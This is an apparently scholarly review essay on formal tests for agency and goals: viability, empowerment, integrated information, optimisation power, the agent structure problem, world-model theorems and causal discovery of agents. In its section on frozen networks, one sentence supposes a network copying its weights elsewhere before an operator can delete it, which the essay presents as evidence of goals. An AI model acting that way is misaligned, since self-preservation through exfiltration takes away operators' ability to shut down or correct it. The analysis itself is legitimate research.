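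A system whose information has negative value might be succeeding at a goal other than survival, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard it as mistaken about the world or as acting wrongly on what it knows. The target-seeking torpedo, which Rosenblueth and colleagues used as an example of purpose, destroys itself when it succeeds. Scrambling its signals would make it last longer, so by this standard a torpedo that hits its target is malfunctioning. Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend viability as a minimal standard because almost any aim pursued over time requires the system to survive. The torpedo must stay intact until it arrives, but the signals from the target don't help it do that.

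It is also unclear how far the standard belongs to the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert write that the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist", although they think it may be possible to derive one from the system's dynamics. They considered measuring viability as the probability that the system stays within a set of viable states, but someone would have to specify the set. Using negative entropy avoids this problem but does not capture identity. A person who turned into a rhinoceros would lose little viability by this measure, because humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy.

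The assessor must also choose the boundary, the timescale and the starting conditions. If food never appeared at either end of the row, for example, the agent would have log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of information about its location, none of it semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching instead for the combination that maximises semantic information, and treating the systems this search finds as agents. They leave open which measure to maximise, and the choice matters because the food-seeker and the food-avoider would have the same amount of semantic information but its value would differ.

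### The forager's threshold

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to a simulated forager. The forager moves across a plane at constant speed, burning fuel, and collects any food within a distance r. When food comes within its sensing range R, it turns and travels straight towards the food. The paper defines the forager's viability as its expected lifetime.

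The researchers added a random error to the forager's sense of direction, of up to 180η degrees to either side, where η runs from 0 to 1. Each detection then provides log₂(1/η) bits of information. They simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels. Lifetimes hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, and then fell sharply.

The threshold follows from geometry. A forager heading for food at the edge of its range, a distance R away, still collects it if its path passes within r of the food, so sin(πη) can be at most r/R. In the simulations, r was 1 and R was 4, so the largest harmless heading error was 14.5 degrees, which gives η = 0.080 and a threshold of 3.64 bits. The threshold was the same at different speeds and for four search strategies.

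Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition requires viability to be preserved exactly, which the 3.64-bit threshold does not quite achieve. Even a small error makes the forager travel slightly farther, which slightly reduces its expected lifetime. Exact preservation would therefore require a perfect sensor, and log₂(1/η) grows without limit as η approaches 0. Someone has to treat the losses below the noise threshold as negligible to get 3.64 bits, much as an assessor of causal states has to choose a tolerance.

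The value of the information also depends on how much food there is. A forager with a useless sensor has an expected lifetime of (s/μ)/(1 − v/v*), where s is its starting fuel, μ is the rate at which it burns fuel, v is its speed, and v* is the speed at which food found by chance replaces the fuel it burns. If it starts with half a tank and v is 40% of v*, it lives 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 times as long as a full tank would last. At 90% of v*, this rises to five times, and above v* the forager can effectively survive indefinitely. A working sensor then no longer matters to survival, although a forager that has one still turns towards food exactly as before.

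Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", although Kolchinsky, a co-author, had earlier called it exogenous. Both descriptions are partly right. The forager's dynamics determine how long it lives, but the modellers decided that lifetime was what mattered. That decision is easy to defend here because a forager without fuel stops working. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) found a similar plateau in the viability of a simulated biosphere of daisies, but did not claim a strict threshold because it lacked a full counterfactual analysis.

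### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much a system can affect its own later observations. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from actions A to later observations S′:

Empowerment = max I(A; S′), over all probability distributions for A

One proposal is that evolved organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, because keeping many options open prepares them for whatever happens next. On this view, having no empowerment is equivalent to death. Empowerment could therefore give a system the goal of staying in control without any designer having chosen it.

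If every action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the system can tell apart. An agent on an open grid can move to any of four neighbouring squares, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves fail and leave it where it is, so it can end up in three places and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The table shows how these values depend on the chosen actions, observations and horizon (the number of steps considered).

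| Choice | Open grid | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| Four moves, one step | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Four moves or staying put, one step | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Four moves, but a blocked move is not an available action | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Four moves, but the agent observes only its column | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Four moves, two steps | 3.17 bits | 2.58 bits |

Researchers have made several of these choices in practice. In the maze that Salge and colleagues describe, staying put counts as an action. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) reports that most work on empowerment uses a fixed set of actions and lets blocked moves leave the agent in place. The paper's own comparison lets the number of actions vary between squares. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that when observations are continuous, someone has to specify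 a resolution or a noise model to keep empowerment finite.

A longer horizon can make empowerment the same at every location. In an empty room of 10 by 10 squares, an agent that can also stay put can get from any square to any other within 18 steps. Its 18-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere, so an agent maximising it has no reason to leave a corner, though it would with a one-step horizon.

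Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows. Suppose flipping a switch up turns the lamp on in half of all rooms and off in the other half. An agent that knows which kind of room it is in has 1 bit of empowerment. For an agent that doesn't know, we average over the rooms before calculating the capacity. The switch's position then carries no information about the lamp, so empowerment is 0.

A more basic problem with using empowerment as a test for goals is that it doesn't depend on the system's policy. The formula covers every possible distribution of actions, whatever the system actually does. A robot therefore has the same empowerment in any given state whether a frozen network or a random number generator is driving it. A system can also have a goal without seeking empowerment. A mouse that goes into a corner for cheese, for example, gives up 0.42 bits of empowerment. Salge and colleagues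 acknowledge that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek a goal state where its empowerment is low.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a related measure that does depend on the policy. The measure is the average mutual information between an agent's actions and later states, given the present state, while the agent follows its usual policy. But a policy that always takes the same action in a given state scores 0 because there is no uncertainty about the action, so an expert who always makes the best move would score lower than a beginner who varies between several.

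*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) combines empowerment with plasticity, which measures how much a system's observations influence its actions. It suggests that a system is an agent if and only if both are above zero. This excludes the rock. However, the paper's main result is a proof that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If both are above zero for the agent, they are also above zero for the environment, so a room is an agent whenever its thermostat is. Semantic information avoids this symmetry because it measures the survival of only one side.

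### Two animats

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) argues that behaviour cannot show whether a goal means anything to the system itself. The animats are simulated creatures, each controlled by a small network with up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. Blocks fall towards them one at a time, and they have to catch those of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 produced animats that never made a mistake.

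Albantakis compares two of these perfect animats. In one, signals travel only forwards, from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. In the other, two hidden elements also affect each other. The description "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" predicts the behavior of both perfectly, because the experimenter used that rule to select them. The description therefore need not correspond to anything inside either animat.

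Finding that the network carries information about the blocks would not settle the matter either. An investigator has to choose which features of the environment to look for, and a correlation between the network's activity and one of those features does not show that the network uses that information. In an earlier, similar experiment, networks with ten hidden elements carried only about 0.6 bits of information about such features beyond what their sensors provided.

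Albantakis instead uses integrated information theory, which measures how much the parts of a system constrain one another. Its quantity Φ is roughly the least information that can be lost by dividing the system into parts. Unlike integrated information decomposition, which sorts statistical dependence, Φ depends on interventions. It is zero for the forward-only animat, because at least one part receives no influence from the rest, and positive for the pair of hidden elements that affect each other. The system's boundary is placed around the set of elements with the highest Φ compared with overlapping sets, so an observer doesn't have to choose it, but still has to choose the elements and the intervention distribution, which is again uniform.

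Albantakis holds that integration is necessary but not sufficient for a system to have goals of its own. It is far too common to be sufficient, since two switches that each copy the other's last position also constrain each other. Φ also contains no information about blocks, so it cannot show whether an animat seeks small or large ones.

The claim that integration is necessary is harder to assess. Seven of the 13 successful populations had no feedback connections, and Albantakis accepts that a forward-only network with enough elements could in principle perform any task. Integration seems to help when resources are limited. Animats evolved more of it in a harder task that required more memory, where it saved elements and connections. This explains why goal-directed systems might often be integrated, but someone who thinks that whether a system has a goal depends only on how it would behave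 in different circumstances can still treat the two animats alike. Treating them differently requires accepting that a goal must belong to a unified whole.

### Three classes of information processing

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, by Brett Kagan and colleagues, also examines the inside of the system, but focuses on how its response to input changes over time. It divides systems into three classes. I is the input, R is the output, and T is the rule that transforms I into R.

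| Class | Rule, leaving out noise | Examples in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| I: reacts without memory | R = αI, where the gain α does not depend on I | Resistors, on/off thermostats |
| II: has memory but follows a fixed rule | R = T[I] | Memristors, "bang bang" thermostats |
| III: changes its own rule | R = Tₜ[I], and the next rule Tₜ₊₁ depends on Tₜ and R | Biological neural networks, recurrent artificial networks |

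A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the past current or voltage through it. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

"Bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control, so the same device appears in both Class I and Class II. Thermostats with separate temperatures for switching on and off need memory, so one could assign them to Class II and the rest to Class I. But even a simple on/off thermostat doesn't fit the Class I formula, which implies that anyone who knows the gain can work out the input from the output, apart from noise. A thermostat set to 20 °C gives the same output at 5 °C as at 15 °C. In the paper's simulation of a Class I thermostat, the gain changes on a fixed schedule regardless of the input, so the device is closer to a timer.

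The line between Class II and Class III is also unstable. Suppose a device receives a bit and either copies or flips it, switching between the two whenever it outputs a 1. Its rule changes in response to its own output, so it seems to belong in Class III. Now let m be 0 when the device is copying and 1 when it is flipping. The output is R = I XOR m, where I is the input, and the next value of m is m XOR R = m XOR I XOR m = I, so m is simply the previous input. The device therefore outputs 1 whenever its input differs from the one before. This is a fixed rule with one bit of memory, which puts the same device in Class II.

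The same redescription works for any Class III system whose rule changes in a fixed way, because we can include the current rule in the system's state. In the paper, an ideal memristor counts as having a fixed rule even though its resistance changes, because the equations governing the change stay the same. The paper's Class III example is a memristor with extra variables that slowly adjust the size and baseline of the input. These variables also follow fixed equations, so this system could be described as having a fixed rule too.

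Using adaptation's slower speed to distinguish it from ordinary memory requires someone to decide how slow a change must be to count as adaptation. The paper detects adaptation by measuring gain over short, overlapping periods and checking whether it drifts, but a Class II device that took hours to settle would also drift during a short test. A frozen recurrent network is in Class II if we count the trace of its earlier inputs as memory, and in Class III if we count it as part of the rule. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on a frame of reference, yet their classification depends on this choice.

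### A system's own variables

Horibe and Suzuki address this problem by distinguishing a system's own coarse-graining from an observer's. A cell's signalling network responds to some molecular differences and ignores others, so it groups molecules whether or not a biologist has described the groups. An observer may use different groups to predict the cell's behaviour.

Horibe and Suzuki use this distinction to define two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the state that a system's regulation anticipates and the state that occurs. The external gap is the difference between the system's own dynamics and an observer's model of it. For example, bacteria usually swim towards sugars and amino acids but turn away when the concentration is dangerously high. An observer who modelled them as sugar-seekers would then be wrong.

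In Horibe and Suzuki's view, an agent must generate its own coarse variables, regulate itself with them, and not have received this organisation from an outside designer. A Watt governor, which uses spinning weights to control the speed of a steam engine, regulates but does not compress information. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns compact descriptions of data, but it does not regulate. Horibe and Suzuki think language models both compress and regulate, but exclude them because designers chose the objective that shaped them. They call the self-organisation of trained networks "structural" and that of bacteria "teleological".

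This last condition cannot be checked from the system's present organisation alone. Horibe and Suzuki accept that the origin of a system's dynamics would matter even if an observer's model matched those dynamics perfectly. A trained network and an exact copy that had arisen without a designer could therefore get different verdicts. But natural selection shaped the bacterium just as training shaped the network. They answer that the bacterium's regulation maintains its own metabolism, whereas the network's serves an objective that someone else set, so the distinction depends on viability.

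A system may also pursue a goal that it did not generate. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) separates goal-directedness from the more demanding abilities to switch goals and to generate them. An assessor who wants to predict what a network will pursue in an untested situation may need to establish only that it is goal-directed.

### Viability for a frozen network

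Before applying viability to a frozen network, an assessor has to decide what must persist. If the weights must persist, the network resembles the rock. Its weights stay the same whatever it observes, so their entropy is zero with or without scrambling, and the network has no semantic information. If viability is measured as negative entropy, deleting the network would not count as a loss, because a memory full of zeros also has zero entropy.

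The case is better when the network controls something that can run down. If a frozen network or a look-up table steered Sowinski and colleagues' forager in the same way as the original rules, the threshold would still be 3.64 bits. The standard then comes from the whole forager's fuel supply, and an assessor can test it by scrambling the sensor. Many deployed networks don't control a body that needs fuel.

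However, operators keep useful networks running and withdraw useless ones. Suppose a network has a 90% chance of being in service after a year, but only a 10% chance if we scramble the questions it receives, because its answers would become worthless. If viability is the probability of remaining in service, the information in the questions has a value of 0.8. The network therefore has semantic information by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's calculation, but so does a thermostat, since its owner will replace it if it stops responding to the temperature.

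López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that persistence alone is too permissive a criterion, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats can be stable. They distinguish an artefact, whose function comes from its user, from an organism, whose parts help to maintain the whole that keeps them working. By this standard, a network in service resembles the kitten that Barandiaran and colleagues describe, which benefits from its mother's warmth but doesn't produce it. An experiment could test this comparison by hiding the network's performance from its operator. Scrambling the network's questions would then no longer affect whether it stayed in service, whereas scrambling the forager's sensor would shorten its life whether or not anyone was watching.

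Selection by training raises a different issue because it happened in the past. Teleosemantics, a view in the philosophy of biology, bases meaning on this kind of history. A frog snaps at small black spots because doing so helped its ancestors catch flies, so on this view the spot means "fly" to the frog. One could argue that a network's goal is whatever earned it reward in training. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject teleosemantics for their purposes because it covers only systems that have undergone selection and depends on the past rather than the system's present dynamics. Training is enough like selection to weaken the first objection, but the second still applies. Two networks with identical weights would behave identically from now on, but if only one came from training, only that one would have a goal under teleosemantics.

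*Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) offers a way to avoid the question by measuring the causal power of information over a system's future, without giving survival a special role. The measure applies directly to a frozen network, but it lacks the standard of success that viability was meant to provide.

The case that a network has viability-based goals would be stronger if it used information about threats to keep itself running, for example by copying its weights elsewhere before an operator could delete them. Scrambling that information would then make the network stop running sooner, even if no one was judging its work.

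## Steering towards a target: optimisation as a dynamical pattern

Viability cannot account for a system like the torpedo, which steers towards an outcome that does nothing for its survival. Another approach is to look for the steering itself. If a process keeps ending in the same few outcomes wherever it starts, and returns to its course after a disturbance, an assessor can identify a target without asking what benefits the system.

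### Optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any state in a wide set, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if it is disturbed on the way. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still converges on the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or return a wrong result after a similar change. Flint treats the whole computer as the system and doesn't assume that one part of it does the optimising.

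A ball in a valley meets the definition. Its basin is every position in the valley, its target is the bottom, and it still gets there if someone pushes it on the way. A barrier would stop the ball, but a robot built to get it to the bottom could lift it over. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, measured partly by robustness, the variety and size of the disturbances a system can withstand. Moving billiard balls don't qualify, because shifting one changes where they all come to rest.

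The thermostat, together with its room and boiler, qualifies too. Suppose it is 5 °C outside and the boiler can keep the room up to 30 degrees warmer than outdoors. The room then ends up close to 20 °C from any starting temperature, and returns there after someone briefly opens a window. But an unheated room also qualifies, because it always ends up at 5 °C. When the weather changes, the unheated room's final temperature matches the new outdoor temperature, while the thermostat keeps its room near 20 °C whenever it is between −10 and 20 °C outside.

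The rock in the pipe is not an optimising system, for the same reason that a bottle cap isn't. Flint discusses the cap because some definitions of optimisation would include it. A cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back spilled water, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Likewise, the rock stays in place but doesn't return if someone knocks it loose. If the pipe narrowed so that the current pushed a loose rock back into the gap, the rock, pipe and current together would be an optimising system.

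A review published with Flint's essay points out that dynamical systems theory already has this concept, called an "attractor". It adds that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbed system still in its basin is just starting from another state. The review's main objection is that the definition doesn't require learning, whereas an agent can steer many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, runaway global warming counts as optimisation for higher temperatures. By contrast, *Defining optimization*, which reports that researchers have no accepted formal definition of optimisation, accepts that attractors are optimisers and treats agents as the more interesting kind.

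The definition also depends on how an assessor describes the system's states. Flint wants to analyse closed physical systems down to the arrangement of their atoms. Under the classical laws of motion, however, two different complete states of a closed system never become the same state. When the ball settles, tiny differences in the motion of the atoms in the ball, ground and air still depend on where it started. The set of possible states shrinks only if the description leaves out those differences, as with Maxwell's demon.

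### Redirectability

A microscopic change can make some optimising systems pursue a new target just as robustly. Flint calls this property retargetability, and Kenton and colleagues call it redirectability. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. A tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the genetic code in all its cells.

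Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's definition doesn't determine which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. Redirectability doesn't obviously help, because intervening on almost any variable changes the distribution of outcomes. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C. Turning its dial up by two degrees makes the room settle at 22 °C, and so does a sensor that reads two degrees too low. A lamp that warms the sensor by two degrees makes the room settle at 18 °C. All three changes redirect the system, even though the lamp is part of the environment.

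Flint rejects the question of which part of a system is the optimiser. Someone working to make money couldn't do so without a liver, but Flint compares asking whether the liver is an optimiser to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This answer is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict where events will end up, but less useful to an assessor who has to decide which component to inspect or switch off. Kenton and colleagues try to identify that component with their own criterion, which picks out what would adapt if actions had different consequences.

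Redirectability might still distinguish the frozen network from the look-up table, but only if the network stores its destination in a few internal values. Changing those values could then send the network somewhere else, while the table would need new entries in a large share of its rows. If the destination is one of the observations, changing that observation redirects both systems equally easily.

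### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how improbable a result is instead of how robustly a system reaches it. The calculation requires an ordering of outcomes from best to worst and a measure over them, such as the probability each would have without any optimisation. The optimisation power of an outcome x is then

log₂ [ 1 / P(an outcome at least as good as x) ]

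An outcome among the best 1/1024 of possibilities scores log₂ 1024 = 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of the second best of eight outcomes, which scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. The table shows how the score for that outcome, B, changes with the ordering and the measure.

| Ordering of outcomes A to H | Measure | Share at least as good as B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
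| A best, H worst | All equally likely | 2/8 | 2 bits |
| H best, A worst | All equally likely | 7/8 | 0.19 bits |
| A best, H worst | A and B have a combined probability of 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| A best, H worst | A and B have a combined probability of 1/1024 | 1/1024 | 10 bits |

Counting outcomes still requires choosing a measure, because someone has to decide what counts as one outcome. A system that reaches the best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits. If an assessor merges the other 1,023 into a single outcome, "failure", and counts the two outcomes equally, the same system scores 1 bit.

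A system can get a positive score without steering. The mouse scores 1 bit when it finds the cheese and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.8 bits, but a mouse that moved at random would average 0.5. An accident can also score highly. If only one rock in 1,024 would fit the pipe, the rock that blocks it scores 10 bits.

Yudkowsky intends a high score as evidence of an optimiser, because a highly improbable success is more surprising without one. A commenter on the essay points out that this inference also depends on what optimisers usually achieve. If every optimiser would reach at least 100 bits, a result of only 10 bits is evidence that none was present. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that the score does not measure difficulty. If one button produces the best possible world and the button next to it produces a taco, pressing the first scores far higher, although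 both are equally easy to press.

The ordering is the greater problem for an observer-independent test, because any result scores highly if the ordering puts it first. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits if someone decides afterwards that it was the goal. Yudkowsky answers that a goal must shorten the total description of what happens, including the description of the goal. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of 30 tosses takes about 30 bits, which cancels the saving. There must also be no better description that leaves out optimisation. Yudkowsky calls this an epistemic criterion more than a physical one, because a sufficiently powerful mind, like Dennett's Martians, would not need to mention goals.

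### From steering to inner structure

Neither definition requires the system to have any particular internal structure. The agent structure problem is to determine when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Scott Garrabrant wrote about the idea in 2019, and John Wentworth's 2022 account made it better known. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) takes agent-like structure to mean a model of the world, a way of planning with it, and a representation of what the system values. It proposes testing many policies in many environments, discarding the policies that perform poorly, and examining what the rest have in common.

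The look-up table is a counterexample, because for any policy that performs well for a limited time, some table performs equally well without a model or a plan. Altair responds by limiting the length of a policy's description. With binary observations, a table doubles in size at each additional step. A network with a billion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, which is enough to store a one-bit action for every history of 33 binary observations, but not for every history of 34.

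Limiting size excludes complete tables, but the remaining policies aren't necessarily agents. In Altair's example, the short rule "stay against the left wall" always finds the exit in mazes without loops. A network could also combine a few such rules with stored answers to common situations. Altair therefore wants a wide range of environments, and suggests testing whether policies still work in new ones, for which a table may have no rows. Even a compact policy that plans might not have a separate world model. It could generate a few possible worlds, improve its plan slightly for each, discard those worlds and start again, so an investigator would never find its overall picture of the world stored in one place.

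Altair hopes to find a formula for the least agent structure a system can have, given its size, how long it has run and how well it has performed. The idea is not yet a precise conjecture, because several of its terms, including "degree of agent structure", are undefined. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* argues that it would be useful to know whether the idea is right. If it is mostly right, behaviour alone sets a minimum for how agentic a system is. If it is wrong, reliable systems could exist without the structure thought to make agents dangerous.

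### World models recoverable from a policy

Researchers have proved theorems about one part of that structure, the world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history as inputs. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. The policy's failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible policy on goals up to a maximum depth n. If δ is 0.1, the policy achieves each of these goals at least 90% as often as the best policy could.

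The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must have at least two actions, its policy must be deterministic, and the environment's probabilities must not change over time. A world model here means an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy determines such an estimate for every transition, with an error of at most

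√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.8, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most √(0.32/90) ≈ 0.06. A policy with a δ of 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, has the same bound at a depth of 901. Agents that achieve very long sequences of sub-goals must therefore have accurate models, even if they often fail.

The proof extracts the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose that stepping left on an icy floor works with probability 0.8. The assessor gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

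- Press button L first, then make ten attempts at the step, of which at most k work.
- Press button R first, then make ten attempts at the step, of which more than k work.

The agent's first action shows which result it treats as more likely. When k is 7, "more than 7" has a probability of 0.678, so the best choice is R. When k is 8, "at most 8" has a probability of 0.624, so the best choice is L. The switch at 8 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.8. The assessor can produce the whole model by repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state, without looking inside the agent.

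Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem did not guarantee that the extracted models would be accurate. Their average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

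*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that limits only the average shortfall across bets and allows random choices. The error bound then no longer approaches zero as n increases. It keeps a term proportional to the average shortfall, because an agent can do well on average while failing every bet about a few transitions.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the requirement to do well on every goal but also allows random policies. The failure rate must then be below 1/2, because an agent that chooses between L and R by tossing a coin always achieves at least half of the best success rate while revealing nothing. For n attempts, which need goals of depth 2n + 1, the error is at most

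√[ 2P(1 − P)L / n ] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln[ 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ]

With P at 0.8, δ at 0.1 and 100 attempts, this is 0.066. Richens and colleagues' bound for a deterministic agent at the same depth is 0.042.

Cifuentes also found that much simpler bets are enough if the policy is deterministic. Suppose a step works with probability 0.2. An optimal agent would rather bet on seven failures in a row (0.8⁷ = 0.210) than on one success (0.2), but would rather bet on one success than on eight failures in a row (0.168). These two choices show that the probability is between 0.188 and 0.204. With more bets of this kind, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is eventually faster than 1/√n.

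The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. Cifuentes's theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent needs to know the transition probabilities only to make its first choice. After that, it can move at random until it has made enough attempts, without knowing when it has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. If the goals referred only to observations and all observations were identical, the agent wouldn't need to know anything about the transitions.

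Nayebi asks what an agent must remember when it can only partially observe its environment. The agent bets on what it will observe after a specified series of actions. If two histories clearly favour opposite sides of a bet, an agent that cannot distinguish them will bet the same way after both and do badly after at least one. Low average shortfall therefore requires a memory that separates those histories. This is close to requiring the memory to capture the environment's causal states, but it needs to capture only the distinctions that the bets test.

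### What the theorems leave open

Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem is often taken to show that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem's "model" is a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state. Their own theorem requires much more, since the extracted model predicts how the environment will respond to any action. But they caution that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

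The theorems don't solve the agent structure problem, because a look-up table with a row for every combination of goal and history would make the same bets as the agent it copied. An assessor would therefore extract the same world model from both. Probing, by contrast, looks for a model in a network's internal activity.

The theorems also do not identify a system's goal. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from an environment and a policy. Their method derives the environment from a policy and a goal, so the assessor has to supply the goal. It also requires a policy that accepts many different goals. The thermostat, the mouse and a frozen network trained for a single task have no input for the bets.

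The theorems may not apply to a policy that accepts many goals if all of them concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that knowing an optimal policy for such goals gives no useful bound on any transition probability. If the agent steps left to reach the cheese, we can infer at most that left is at least as likely as right to succeed. The probabilities could be 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.02 and 0.01.

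A policy can also do without a memory that its task never tests. The reset-and-hold controller, for example, forgets the last report in mode β. While the bit is held, the next report will be 1 with probability 0.68 after a 1 and 0.32 after a 0, so an agent that bet on the next report without remembering the last one would on average fall at least 26% short of the best possible success rate. The controller never has to make that bet, so forgetting the report doesn't hurt its performance.

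## Adapting when the consequences of action change

The world-model theorems work only if the assessor already knows the goal. Kenton and colleagues propose a way to find both the agent and its goal by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

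Most physical processes don't adapt like this. Altitude affects air temperature by the same law in every country, however mountainous. Researchers who build causal models often assume that all mechanisms are independent in this way, so that changing one doesn't change the others. Kenton and colleagues look for agents where that assumption fails.

### A mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Unlike the mouse in the earlier examples, it cannot see where the cheese is. It chooses left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its new position (X) is on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

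pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

An ordinary causal graph of this situation has arrows from D to X and from X to U. A mechanised causal graph adds a node for the rule that produces each variable. The added nodes are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice (p) and the distribution of the cheese (q). Arrows can also run between these mechanisms. To find them, an experimenter changes one mechanism, holds all but one of the others fixed, and checks whether the remaining one responds.

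| p | q | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | If it chooses left | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

If the mouse knows about each change and follows the best rule, moving the cheese to the left (q = 0.1) makes the mouse switch from going right to going left. Ice that usually carries it the wrong way (p = 0.25) has the same effect, so the graph has arrows from both p and q to the mouse's rule. Making the ice only a little worse (p = 0.6) doesn't change the rule. One experiment in which the rule changes is enough to establish an arrow, but if the rule stays the same, the change to p or q may just have been too small.

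### Decisions, utilities and assumptions

The mouse responds to both p and q, but it cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate means from ends by cutting the links from a variable to its effects. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese 90% of the time wherever it ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to p. The cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is no such link to cut, and the mouse still responds to q.

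The response to q must also disappear when the mouse's choice has no effect. If the mouse ends up on the right with probability 0.75 whatever it chooses, left and right give the same chance of cheese for any value of q, so a change in q gives the mouse no reason to switch. An arrow that meets both conditions is called terminal. The algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of it. In this example, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is neither. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

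Habit can cause the algorithm to misclassify a decision. If the mouse kept running towards the more likely side after its movements had stopped making any difference, the algorithm would remove the terminal arrow and no longer label the mouse's move as a decision, even if the mouse adapted perfectly whenever adapting mattered.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels every variable correctly under five assumptions:

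- Agents maximise expected utility after every change to a mechanism, which implies that they know about the change.
- Agents always break ties in the same way, so they never switch rules for no reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its immediate causes in any deterministic way.
- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.

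The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that only decisions have incoming terminal arrows, which excludes in advance any non-agent that would pass the test. It shows that the procedure is reliable in systems where this kind of adaptation and decision-making coincide, but not that they always coincide.

The assumption about separate groups fails in some realistic cases. If a robot assists a person and both have the same utility, the algorithm counts them as one agent. It can also miss an agent whose choice affects its own utility only by changing how another agent behaves.

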